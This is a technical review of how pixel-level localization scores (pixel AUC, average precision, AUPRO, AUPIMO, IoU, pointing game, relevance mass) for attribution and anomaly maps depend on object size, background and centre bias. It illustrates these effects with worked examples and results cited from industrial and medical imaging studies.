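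Small objects that usually appear in the same place raise a related problem, since a method can find them without using the image. Deng (2026) tested for this in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* with a simpler measure than pixel AUC, the share of defects for which a detector raised an alarm and its highest-scoring locations overlapped the defect. One detector scored 68.7% on one set of images. It still scored 68.0% when Deng compared the same maps with defect masks from other images in the set, so almost all of its apparent success came from where the defects usually were.

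Eight of the nine combinations of detector and imaging technique showed no clear advantage for the correct masks. On a separate dataset of magnetic tiles, two detectors reached 26.0% and 30.1% with the correct masks but 5.8% and 6.9% with the other masks, so they were responding to the individual defects. Researchers could apply the same check to attribution maps by scoring each map against the masks of other images.

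### Boxes and masks in the malaria study

The malaria study by Kellener and colleagues, which compared boxes with tighter masks, also shows the effect of object size. Its 886 infected images come from a dataset of 1,364 images with about 80,000 labelled cells. The classifier distinguished infected from uninfected samples with 96% accuracy.

| Score | With masks | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC-Judd | 0.785 | 0.783 |
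| Median AUC-Judd | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| Mean average precision | 0.221 | 0.298 |
| Median average precision | 0.175 | 0.264 |

Replacing a box with a mask turns the corners of the box into background. The corners are a tiny part of the background, so they hardly change the FPR. A Grad-CAM highlight is too blurred to separate a cell from the corners around it, so the TPR also stays about the same. Pixel AUC therefore barely changes, and neither does AUC-Judd, which is practically equal to it for objects of this size.

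Precision changes more because it is the share of the highlighted area that lies on the object. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, so if a highlight covers the whole square evenly, counting only the circle as the object multiplies precision by 0.79. In the malaria study, average precision with masks was 74% of its value with boxes. If infected cells are roughly round, the masks' smaller area could account for most of the drop.

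The similar AUC-Judd scores cannot establish that all the masks lie inside their boxes and are not faulty, although Kellener and colleagues draw that conclusion from them. If the segmentation software had outlined only the left half of every cell, a highlight that covered the whole cell would still have the same TPR and nearly the same FPR. Checking the masks requires comparing them with an expert's outlines.

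With masks, the median score was 0.921 but the mean was only 0.785, so the lower-scoring half of the images must have averaged between 0.57 and 0.65. The map therefore did well on many images and not much better than chance on many others. This could happen if a blurred highlight covered the infected cells in some images and missed them in others, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm it.

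A map can have a high AUC-Judd and a low average precision. For example, a map that highlights all the infected cells and 16% of the background has an area under the curve of 0.92. If the cells cover 3% of the image, its precision is 0.16. Both figures are close to the medians in the study.

The paper also wrongly gives 0.5 as the lowest possible AUC. That value is the average for random maps, and a map that ranks every object pixel last has a pixel AUC of 0, or an AUC-Judd of 0.001 if the object has 500 pixels. The paper makes the same mistake about average precision, giving the object share as the minimum when it is roughly the average for random maps. In the 16-pixel example, the object share is 0.25, but a map that ranks the object last has an average precision of 0.167.

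### Near-perfect scores in defect localization

The best evidence on small objects comes from factory inspection. Most inspection methods learn from images of flawless products and give each pixel of a new image an anomaly score, which is higher where the product looks unusual. Researchers compare these anomaly maps with defect masks using the same pixel AUC, usually pooled over a test set, although the maps don't explain a classifier.

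Defects are often very small. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* (Tao, Gong and colleagues, 2022) notes that some occupy only a few pixels of a high-resolution image. Rafiei and colleagues found that the share of pixels that were defective ranged from 0.21% to 12.39% across 21 inspection problems. In MVTec-AD, the most common benchmark, the average was 3.32%, ranging from 0.25% for screws to 11.72% for metal nuts.

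*Towards Accurate Unified Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) gives a much higher average for MVTec-AD, 13.17%. Flawless images make up only about a quarter of the test images, so including them in one average but not the other would not explain the difference. Rafiei and colleagues list a share for every product, which makes their figures easier to check, and none of their 15 MVTec-AD shares is as high as 13.17%.

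Scores on this benchmark are close to the maximum. *Industrial Surface Defect Detection via Diffusion Generation and Asymmetric Student-Teacher Network* (2026) reports an average of 0.983 for its own method, including 0.996 for hazelnuts and 0.994 for metal grids. Scores this high can occur with very different amounts of false highlighting, depending on the size of the defect. The table is for a two-value map that covers the whole defect and has a pixel AUC of 0.98, which means an FPR of 0.04.

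| Product | Defect share | Highlighted area relative to the defect | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw | 0.25% | 17 times | 0.06 |
| MVTec-AD average | 3.32% | 2.2 times | 0.46 |
| Metal nut | 11.72% | 1.3 times | 0.77 |

Real maps show a similar gap. *Towards Accurate Unified Anomaly Segmentation* compares its own method, UniAS, with several others on VisA, a benchmark with small defects. It reports average precision and the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the highlighted area and the mask, divided by the sum of their areas.

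| Method | Pixel AUC | Average precision | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVQ-Trans | 0.984 | 0.332 | 0.267 |
| UniAD | 0.984 | 0.343 | 0.189 |
| UniAS | 0.978 | 0.401 | 0.325 |
| RD4AD | 0.970 | 0.382 | 0.083 |
| DeSTSeg | 0.943 | 0.334 | 0.235 |

HVQ-Trans has the highest pixel AUC of the five and the lowest average precision. On MVTec-AD, DeSTSeg had the lowest pixel AUC in the paper's comparison (0.944) but the second-highest average precision (0.592). The paper attributes the high pixel AUCs partly to enlarging coarse maps, because the enlarged maps tend to cover the whole defect and part of its surroundings.

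The Dice scores are weaker evidence because they depend on a cut-off. The paper chose the cut-off that maximized precision plus recall (the TPR) for each product. This rule can select an extreme cut-off that highlights almost everything or almost nothing. RD4AD's average precision of 0.382 is possible only if other cut-offs gave an average Dice of about 0.3 or more, so its Dice score of 0.083 probably reflects the rule more than the maps.

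Bertoldo and colleagues also found that scores clustered near the maximum in a larger comparison of 13 models on the 27 products in MVTec-AD and VisA, with average pixel AUCs from 0.945 to 0.989. The researchers also measured how much of each defect a model found when it was allowed to highlight at most one in 10,000 pixels of the flawless images. On this much stricter measure, the averages ranged from 0.22 to 0.63.

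PaDiM with a small network and PatchCore with a large one had similar pixel AUCs, 0.969 and 0.985, but scored 0.22 and 0.62 on the stricter measure. In another example, a model had a pixel AUC of 0.987 on images of pills but gave higher anomaly scores to parts of a flawless pill than to the defect on a damaged one.

Rafiei and colleagues compared eleven methods and likewise found that the pixel AUCs clustered together, while precision-based measures were lower and more spread out. The gap between the two kinds of measure was larger for products with smaller defects, which they attribute to imbalance. Some of this gap would appear even if the maps were equally good for every product, because precision falls as the object share shrinks if the TPR and FPR stay the same. A wider spread between methods also doesn't prove that a measure is better, since some of the spread could be noise.

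Bao and colleagues tested liver scans that combine small abnormalities with a large, easy background. Two methods, SimpleNet and PatchCore, had pixel AUCs of 0.975 and 0.964. Their AUCs for identifying which scans contained a tumour were only 0.72 and 0.60, where chance is 0.5. Their Dice scores for outlining the tumours were 0.12 and 0.10. The cut-off for Dice was fixed at 0.5, and the researchers say adjusting it could improve the results.

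But small objects do not guarantee a high pixel AUC. In the 2026 comparison with the 0.983 average, RealNet scored only 0.546 on capsules, where defects cover less than 1% of the pixels. *A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports pixel AUCs of 0.59, 0.66 and 0.76 for three methods on thyroid images, with average precision between 0.14 and 0.24. Healthy tissue in these scans can get anomaly scores as high as a nodule's, so including more of this tissue does not raise the AUC.

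## Measures that treat size differently

Pixel AUC rises when an image gains background that is easy to rank low, and it is close to its maximum for most small defects. Other measures ignore easy background, limit the false positive rate, give every region the same weight, or compare the highlighted area with the object's area. Each removes one effect of size, but most introduce another.

### Average precision

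In the 16-pixel example the object pixels rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th. Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision at these four ranks:

AP = (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/7) / 4 = 0.830.

A background pixel lowers AP only if it ranks above an object pixel, so the 108 bottom-ranked pixels added earlier left AP at 0.830. Replacing each background pixel with ten copies lowered AP to 0.587, because the last two object pixels moved to ranks 13 and 34 and the precision at those ranks fell to 3/13 and 4/34.

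AP estimates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) by adding up rectangles. The curve plots precision against the TPR, also called recall. Some programs join the points with straight lines instead. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) notes that this overestimates the area. xaitimesynth uses straight lines and gives the example an AUPRC of 0.884.

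The difference is largest for maps with many ties. A constant map has a single point, with precision π (the object share) and a TPR of 1, so its AP is π. xaitimesynth draws a line to that point from a precision of 1 at a TPR of 0, and the area under that line is (1 + π)/2. In the example, a constant map scores 0.625 instead of 0.25.

### Correcting for chance

Random maps also have an average AP close to π on full-sized images. For a 5,000-pixel object in a 224 by 224 image, the average is 0.0002 above π. On very small grids, the average can be well above π, and in the 16-pixel example it is 0.369.

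A perfect map scores 1 however much of the image the object covers. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, makes this point and warns against comparing AP between datasets with different shares of positives.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tests how well detectors find unexpected objects in road scenes. These objects cover 14.4% of the scored pixels in one dataset and 0.3% in the other, and those fractions are the chance levels for AUPRC. One detector, an ensemble of networks, had an AUPRC of 0.177 on the first dataset and 0.011 on the second. The first score is 16 times higher but barely above chance, while the second is more than three times its chance level.

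One correction is

(AP − π) / (1 − π),

which gives 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect map. The 16-pixel example scores (0.830 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.774. xaitimesynth offers this correction as an option, but because it uses straight lines, a constant map gets a corrected score of 0.5 instead of 0.

Another option is to divide AP by π, so that values above 1 are better than chance. The two corrections can rank datasets differently. The ensemble's corrected scores, 0.038 and 0.008, still favour the first dataset, but its ratios, 1.2 and 3.6, favour the second. The ratio's maximum, 1/π, also varies by object.

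The first correction fixes the two ends of the scale, but the values between them still depend on object size. A two-value map that highlights 90% of the object and 5% of the background has a corrected AP of 0.13 if the object covers 1% of the image and 0.75 if it covers 30%. The correction also makes the score respond to easy background again. Adding the 108 bottom-ranked pixels raises the earlier example's corrected AP from 0.774 to 0.825, because it lowers π without lowering AP.

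### The dispute over class imbalance

Many researchers prefer AP when positives are rare. Chan and colleagues made AUPRC their main pixel measure for this reason. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, repeats the argument that the many normal cases may dominate the ROC area.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject this argument in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They see no grounds for calling the ROC area misleading, and they argue that AUPRC is lower under imbalance because it measures something else and that it has no clear interpretation. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPRC is better under imbalance and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

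McDermott and colleagues pair their formula for the ROC area, 1 minus the mean FPR at the object pixels' values, with one for the precision-recall area:

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of (FPR / share of all pixels above the threshold)

If the share also includes pixels exactly at the threshold, this expression equals AP. These are the terms for the 16-pixel example:

| Object pixel | FPR | Share of all pixels at or above it | FPR / share |
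|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 2/16 | 0 |
| 13 | 1/12 | 4/16 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 3/12 | 7/16 | 0.571 |
| **Mean** | **0.083** | | **0.226** |

AP is therefore 1 − 0.75 × 0.226 = 0.830.

The share is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it makes false positives there lower AP more. In the example, swapping the values 14 and 13 corrects one wrongly ordered pair, and so does swapping 11 and 10. Either swap raises pixel AUC to 0.938, but the first raises AP to 0.893 and the second only to 0.854.

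McDermott and colleagues present this preference for high-ranked corrections as a theorem, but it has exceptions. In a ranking that starts with four background pixels, followed by three object pixels, one background pixel and one object pixel, swapping the 4th and 5th pixels raises AP by 0.0125, while swapping the 8th and 9th raises it by 0.0139. An attribution map could have this pattern if its highest values were on a watermark.

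The emphasis on the top of the ranking is often useful for localization because a reader notices the highest values in a heatmap. Suppose a 224 by 224 image contains a 500-pixel object and a 500-pixel watermark, and the map ranks the whole watermark first, then the whole object, then everything else. The pixel AUC is 0.990, but the AP is 0.31. AP describes this map better because a reader would see the watermark first.

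Pixel AUC is more sensitive than AP to parts of the object that a map misses. In the 16-pixel example, if the object pixel with value 10 drops to the bottom of the ranking, pixel AUC falls from 0.917 to 0.729, while AP falls from 0.830 to 0.750.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for tasks such as information retrieval, where high-ranked false positives are harmful, and AUROC when it isn't yet known how the scores will be used. By this standard, AP suits a study of what people see in heatmaps, and pixel AUC one of whether the whole object outranks the background. Van Calster and colleagues object that AUPRC does not directly count true negatives, which matter in most medical decisions. That objection is weaker for images because many true negatives are pixels of empty sky or the black border of a scan.

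Pooling pixels from many images could also give an advantage to images with large objects, because more of their pixels are positive. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, and repeatedly adjusted the ranking to improve the overall score. Optimizing AUPRC favoured the group with more positives, and in one version the ROC area of the other group fell. Computing AP for each image and averaging the results avoids this problem.

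### Giving every region the same weight

A mask can contain several separate regions, such as two scratches on one product. Suppose one region has 900 pixels and the other has 100, and a map covers all of the larger region and none of the smaller. The TPR is 0.9 because every pixel counts equally. The average of the two regions' own TPRs is (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5.

This average is the per-region overlap (PRO). For K regions C₁, …, C_K and a highlighted area H,

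PRO = (1/K) × Σₖ |H ∩ Cₖ| / |Cₖ|.

To compute AUPRO, a program finds the connected regions in all the masks of the test set, plots PRO against the FPR at each threshold, and divides the area under the curve up to an FPR limit by that limit, so that the maximum is 1. If the map in the example ranks the larger region above all the background and the smaller one below all the background within the limit, its AUPRO is 0.5.

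The usual limit is 0.3, which *Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection* (2025) still used. In *EfficientAD*, Batzner, Heckler and König (2023) explain that a method that highlights more than 30% of the defect-free pixels is of limited use. *The MVTec 3D-AD Dataset for Unsupervised 3D Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2021) strongly discourages higher limits. Even 0.3 is high for a small defect. If a defect covers 0.25% of the image, 30% of the background is about 120 times the defect's area.

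The limit also changes the chance level. A random map highlights equal fractions of the regions and the background on average, so its AUPRO is half the limit, or 0.15 for a limit of 0.3 and 0.025 for a limit of 0.05. Scores with different limits are therefore not comparable. Bertoldo and colleagues found that the code published with one detection method did not apply the limit, which raised its scores.

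Batzner and colleagues scored ten methods in several ways. These are the results for four of them on VisA, the benchmark with small defects:

| Method | AUPRO, limit 0.3 | AUPRO, limit 0.05 | Pixel AUC, limit 0.05 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD-M | 0.940 | 0.759 | 0.869 | 0.408 |
| Student–Teacher | 0.930 | 0.750 | 0.827 | 0.362 |
| PatchCore | 0.797 | 0.494 | 0.650 | 0.278 |
| DSR | 0.681 | 0.495 | 0.665 | 0.411 |

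Of the ten methods, DSR has the lowest AUPRO at a limit of 0.3 but the highest AUPRC. This is probably because its highest scores are mostly on defects, but it ranks other defective pixels far down. Region weighting cannot be the main reason, because DSR also does poorly on the pixel AUC with a limit of 0.05. Changing the limit can also reverse a comparison. On MVTec-AD, PatchCore leads DSR by 0.927 to 0.908 at a limit of 0.3 but trails it by 0.686 to 0.789 at 0.05.

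Van Calster and colleagues criticize limits of this kind in medicine. The tolerable false positive rate depends on how common the condition is and how many cases the test finds, so no fixed limit suits every use. With a limit, the area also no longer equals the probability of ranking a random pair correctly.

Weighting regions equally gives small errors in the masks a large effect on the score. If a mask contains a real defect of 999 pixels and one stray pixel labelled by mistake, each counts for half of that image's PRO. Bertoldo and colleagues found many such tiny regions in VisA's masks. They also found that AUPRO is much slower to compute than pixel AUC because it requires identifying connected regions.

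Many attribution studies use images with one object, which often forms a single region. When it does, PRO equals the TPR for that image. Regions do not always correspond to objects, however. A fence post in front of a dog can split the dog's mask into two regions, and two overlapping sheep can merge into one.

Chan and colleagues also count how many regions a detector finds. A region counts as found if its overlap with the detection, measured by a modified IoU, exceeds a cut-off. They combine missed regions and false detections into an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, and average it over several cut-offs. The best detector on their dataset with larger objects had an AUPRC of 0.855 but an average F1 of 0.345. All the detectors had more difficulty with smaller objects, and the pixel-based score partly hides this.

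### A stricter limit and one score per image

AUPIMO, the area under the per-image overlap curve, is the stricter measure on which Bertoldo and colleagues found average scores between 0.22 and 0.63. It plots each defective image's TPR against the average FPR on flawless images only. The area covers FPRs from L = 10⁻⁵ to U = 10⁻⁴, on a logarithmic axis:

AUPIMO = (1 / ln(U/L)) × ∫ TPR d(ln FPR).

The logarithmic axis gives more weight to the lowest false positive rates. Suppose a map finds 20% of a defect until the FPR reaches 3.16 × 10⁻⁵, and 80% after that. This point is halfway along the logarithmic axis, so the score is 0.5. On a linear axis it would be 0.66.

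AUPIMO leaves the background of the defective image out of the calculation, so the defect's share of the image has no direct effect. It therefore ignores false positives in that image. A model that gave high values to every pixel of a defective image and low values to every pixel of flawless images would score 1 without locating any defect. Large regions still outweigh small ones within an image.

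AUPIMO is difficult to apply to attribution maps because it needs images without the object and values that are comparable between images. Dividing each map by its maximum would not help, because every map would then have at least one pixel with a value of 1. In a 224 by 224 image, one pixel is an FPR of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so part of AUPIMO's FPR range could not be reached.

### Averaging IoU over cut-offs

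Intersection over union (IoU) compares the highlighted area with the object, so it penalizes both highlighting outside the object and missing parts of it. Aksoy reported the area under the IoU curve for cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 and did not divide it by the width of this range, so the maximum score is 0.9.

Aksoy also divided the 500 skin lesions by size. Small lesions covered up to 6.9% of the image and large ones at least 14.4%. Blur IG is a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image.

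| Method | Small lesions | Medium lesions | Large lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.106 | 0.160 | 0.254 |
| LIME | 0.061 | 0.139 | 0.194 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.171 |
| Blur IG | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.096 |

Blur IG ranks second of seven methods on small lesions and sixth on large ones. Aksoy concludes that the methods depend on lesion size to different degrees. The change in ranking supports this, but the rise in the other scores is harder to interpret because IoU depends on object size. A map that highlights the whole image has an IoU equal to the lesion's share of the image, so it would score at least twice as high on the large lesions as on the small ones without locating anything.

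Because the cut-offs are fixed, an outlier can also change the score. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the 16-pixel map has a mean IoU of 0.42 over the 19 cut-offs. Raising its highest value from 16 to 1,600 before rescaling lowers the mean to 0.25, because only that pixel is then above any of the cut-offs.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* raises another objection, that IoU favours maps covering the whole object, although a classifier may need only part of it. The earlier map, which covers one fifth of the dog, has an IoU of 0.20 even if the model relied on that part alone.

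### The highest values and the total attribution

The pointing game checks only whether the highest pixel is inside the mask and ignores every other pixel. The 16-pixel example passes, so it scores 1. A study reports the fraction of images that pass. Background matters only if it contains the highest value, but a large object is easier to hit by chance, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* notes that always pointing to the centre of the image already does well.

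The same paper introduced two measures that use more of the map. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of object pixels. In the example, K is 4 and three of the top four pixels are object pixels, so the score is 0.75. Easy background does not change the score, but with ten copies of each background pixel, only two of the top four are object pixels and the score falls to 0.50. Pixels below the top K do not affect the score, so the last object pixel could move from 7th to 16th place without changing it.

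Relevance mass accuracy is the sum of the attributions inside the mask divided by the sum over the whole image. It depends on the attribution values, not just their ranks. For the 16-pixel map, it is (16 + 15 + 13 + 10) / 136, or 0.40. Squaring every value raises it to 0.50, and adding 10 to every value lowers it to 0.32, although neither changes the ranking.

Adding easy background leaves this score unchanged only if its attribution is exactly zero. If each of the 108 extra pixels had a value of 0.5, still below everything else in the map, together they would add 54 to the total and lower the score from 0.40 to 0.28. The values also have to be non-negative, because a sum of 5 inside the mask and −4 outside would give a ratio of 5.

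Missing part of the object does not lower a map's relevance mass accuracy. The map of one fifth of the dog scores 1, and so would a map of a single pixel on the dog. The measure is therefore suitable for testing whether attribution stays on the object, but not whether it covers the object.

Ranking and mass measures can lead to different conclusions about real maps. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* compared explanations of pressure recordings from the oesophagus. One map was the difference between a recording and a generated healthy version of it. Another was produced by Integrated Gradients with the healthy version as the baseline. The two maps had similar AUPRCs (0.33 and 0.32), but only 13% of the first map's attribution was inside the mask, compared with 28% of the second's.

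*SAIL* uses both relevance measures to test whether attribution stays within the retina, and also adds up the attribution in each retinal layer. A constant map's relevance mass accuracy equals the mask's share of the image, so this baseline is higher for a mask of the whole retina than for a mask of one lesion.

### Comparing the measures

In the table, "object share" means a change in the object's size while the TPR and FPR at each threshold stay the same. "Map scale" means a change to the map's values that keeps their order within each image. The last column describes images with several regions.

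| Measure | Object share | Easy background | Map scale | Region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel AUC | No effect | Raises score | No effect | Large regions dominate |
| Average precision | Lower for small objects | No effect | No effect | Large regions dominate |
| Chance-corrected AP | Usually lower for small objects | Raises score slightly | No effect | Large regions dominate |
| AUPRO | No effect | Raises score | Matters if it differs between images | Equal weight |
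| AUPIMO | No direct effect | Raises score if added to flawless images | Matters if it differs between images | Large regions dominate within an image |
| Threshold-averaged IoU | Lower for small objects | No effect below the lowest cut-off | Changes score | Large regions dominate |
| Pointing game | Small objects are harder to hit | No effect | No effect | One hit in any region is enough |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Lower for small objects | No effect | No effect | Large regions dominate |
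| Relevance mass accuracy | Lower for small objects | No effect if exactly zero, otherwise lowers score | Changes score | Depends on attribution, not area |

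## What a high localization score says about the model

A high pixel AUC shows that a map has higher values on the object than on the background. This implies that the map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model used, only if the model relied on the object. The mask doesn't indicate whether it did, yet people often take a high AUC as evidence of faithfulness.

Here are four possible outcomes for a classifier that labels a photograph "cow":

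| The model relies on | The map highlights | Pixel AUC | Faithful map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cow | The cow | High | Yes |
| The cow | The grass | Low | No |
| The grass | The grass | Low | Yes |
| The grass | The cow | High | No |

If the model relies on the cow, the faithful map gets the higher score. If it relies on the grass, the unfaithful map does.

### When the evidence lies outside the mask

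*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) describes a tumour classifier trained on X-rays that have a small cross at the bottom whenever they show a tumour. The classifier learns to detect the cross. A map that highlights only the cross is therefore correct, but its pixel AUC against the tumour mask is just under 0.5, about the same as a blank map's.

Something similar happens with ordinary photographs. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods and found a picture of a train in which all of them highlighted the tracks. Most training photographs of trains also show tracks, so the classifier had probably learned to use them. If a map highlighted only the tracks, and they covered 10% of the background, its score would be (1 + 0 − 0.1) / 2, or 0.45.

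Stalder and colleagues accept that a classifier may use only part of an object, such as a face, but argue that several segmentation measures together still give a standardized assessment. They also scored constant masks for comparison. On 1,000 COCO photographs, an empty mask had a higher pixel accuracy (70.4%) than any of the six methods, because most pixels are background. Pixel AUC avoids this problem because every constant map scores 0.5.

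### A perfect score without a model

Pixel AUC is more vulnerable to a map whose values depend only on distance from the centre of the image, with closer pixels getting higher values. Such a map contains no information about the model or the picture. Yet if the target region is a centred disc of any size that fits in the image, the pixel AUC is exactly 1, because every pixel inside the disc is closer to the centre than every pixel outside it.

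Other centred shapes score almost as well. A centred square that covers a quarter of a square image gets 0.99. The score falls as the object moves away from the centre. A small object halfway between the centre and the edge gets about 0.80, because about 20% of the image is closer to the centre (π × 0.25² = 0.196). If small objects were equally likely to be anywhere in the image, their average score would be 0.5.

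The centre map's average score on a dataset measures how centred the objects are. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so an attribution method can get a high score just by favouring the middle. This bias also makes a centre map a strong predictor of eye fixations.

### The case for localization scores

In their 2019 paper on XRAI, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared localization with their variant of the insertion test, which sharpens a blurred image and tracks the classifier's confidence. These are the results of this blur test with two networks, for the five methods that they also scored against ImageNet object masks:

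| Method | AUC against masks | Blur test, ResNet-50 | Blur test, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.760 | 0.703 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.575 | 0.601 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.515 | 0.530 |
| Integrated Gradients, four random baselines | 0.709 | 0.623 | 0.595 |

Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the two rankings are similar and suggest using the blur test in place of localization when a dataset has no masks. The rank correlation between the AUC and the blur test is 0.9 for Inception and 0.6 for ResNet-50. Both tests rank XRAI and Grad-CAM above all three versions of Integrated Gradients, although Grad-CAM's localization AUC is only 0.013 higher than that of the best version. Five methods are too few to establish a general rule, especially since three are variants of Integrated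 Gradients and XRAI is built on it.

The agreement could also arise partly because both measures tend to give compact highlights higher scores. Smoothing a grainy map can raise its pixel AUC, as an earlier example showed. The blur test uses compressed file size to measure how much of the image has been restored, and scattered sharp pixels compress poorly. XRAI has a further advantage on masks because it builds its highlights from segments that follow edges in the image. These segments would fit the object well even if the model used only part of it.

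The blur test included two controls that the mask comparison lacked, a random map and an edge detector. When Kapishnikov and colleagues measured ResNet-50's accuracy instead of its confidence, the edge detector scored 0.552, higher than the 0.527 for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. Without similar controls for the masks, it is unclear how close a map made without the model could come to Grad-CAM's 0.742.

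Localization is still reasonable evidence about an attribution method. An accurate classifier trained on varied photographs probably relies at least partly on the objects, so a method that consistently highlights the background is suspect. Measuring localization also doesn't require altering the images, unlike tests such as insertion and deletion.

Tests that run the model can also give good scores to uninformative maps. Domeniconi and colleagues made a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, it scored about as well as real attribution maps on Average Drop, a common test of how much confidence a model loses when the image is masked with the map. The same map's pixel AUC would be about 0.5. Agreement between two tests with such different weaknesses is stronger evidence than either result alone.

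### Controls in a video study

The two kinds of test sometimes rank methods differently. For example, the lung-scan study by Brocki and colleagues ranked Integrated Gradients joint third on AUC but last on fidelity. Two studies from 2026 include maps made without using the model, which makes such disagreements easier to interpret.

In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested attribution maps for a video classifier on 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes around the hands and objects in 4,645 frames. The methods included MambaLRP, which traces the prediction backwards through the network, and their own method, READ. They recorded how often a map's highest value fell inside a box, and measured faithfulness as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. They also replaced the network's weights with random ones and correlated the new maps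 with the originals.

| Map | Peak inside a box | Faithfulness | Correlation after randomizing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.451 | 0.05 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.364 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.205 | 0.01 |
| Centre control | 0.70 | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.281 | 0.06 |
| Random control | 0.44 | −0.031 | 1.00 |

Integrated Gradients localizes no better than a fixed centre map when only the peaks are scored, and Layer-CAM does worse. But both are clearly more faithful than the centre map, so a map that fails to beat a control on localization is not necessarily uninformative. MambaLRP and READ lead on both localization and faithfulness.

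The study also found a bias towards particular frames. On instructional videos, Layer-CAM gave its highest value to the first frame in 72% and 68% of clips with the two larger networks, compared with 3% expected by chance. This made it worse than a random map at finding the step that annotators had marked. The same bias would have raised its score if the marked steps had usually come first.

### Heatmaps for an AI-image detector

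In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated product-review photographs and tested whether heatmaps could serve as evidence for its verdicts. They scored 15 attribution methods and three controls on 200 photographs that an AI tool had edited in one place. The mask was the area the tool had been asked to change.

For the faithfulness test, they blurred the highest-ranked parts of each map and measured how far the detector's score fell, compared with the fall for a random map. They measured overlap with average precision instead of pixel AUC. These are six of the results:

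| Map | Average precision | Extra fall compared with a random map |
|---|---|---|
| Region ensemble (their own method) | 0.466 | 0.155 |
| Centre control | 0.462 | 0.037 |
| Edge control | 0.380 | 0.015 |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.176 |
| Random control | 0.170 | 0 |
| Pool decomposition (their own method) | 0.138 | 0.045 |

The centre map overlapped the edits almost as much as the best method did, but its effect on the detector was not clearly different from a random map's. Occlusion, which hides one patch at a time and records the change in the output, overlapped the edits much less than the centre map did but had a far larger effect on the detector. Pool decomposition overlapped the edits less than a random map did and still passed the faithfulness test. Twelve of the 15 methods passed, but the centre and edge controls did not.

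A faithfulness ranking depends on the detector and on how the test removes pixels. Kuturin and colleagues point out that occlusion works by blurring, so a test that also blurs may favour it. On an earlier version of the detector, filling the hidden regions with an average colour instead of a blur reversed the sign of the result for their region-based methods. That version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of the methods beat a random map on it.

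The newer detector flagged only 75 of the 200 edited photographs. On the other 125, even a map that overlapped the edit perfectly would have no detection to explain. When Kuturin and colleagues gave every missed photograph a score of zero, the region ensemble's average precision fell from 0.466 to 0.200, and the centre map's fell from 0.462 to 0.175.

Another test used 60 entirely AI-generated images. These have no background, so pixel AUC would be undefined, but blurring can still be used. Eight of the methods beat a random map, and the centre map did significantly worse than random.

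### A tumour classifier that may rely on context

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a possible case of a model using evidence outside the mask. Their network classifies brain scans as healthy or as one of three tumour types with 97.9% accuracy. They measured localization as "lift", the share of the attribution inside the tumour divided by the tumour's share of the image, so a uniform map scores 1.

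With their own attribution method, the median lift was 4.20 for meningiomas and 1.73 for gliomas. The map's highest value was inside the tumour in 75.1% of meningioma images but only 23.6% of glioma images. Tumour size explains little of this difference, since meningiomas cover 4.7% of the image on average and gliomas cover 3.9%.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that maps score lower for gliomas than for meningiomas because of what the classifier uses. Meningiomas have sharp edges and a fairly uniform appearance. Gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling that the mask leaves out, and the classifier may use this swelling to recognize them. If so, a faithful map would score poorly. They did not test this explanation, and the maps may instead be worse for gliomas.

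Hiding pixels on each side of the mask's edge could help distinguish the two. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, do this for models that outline objects. They hide the top 20% of attributed pixels inside the mask, then separately the top 20% outside it, and compare the effects on the model's confidence. They treat a large effect from hiding pixels outside the mask as undesirable, but for the glioma classifier it would suggest that the highlights outside the tumour are correct.

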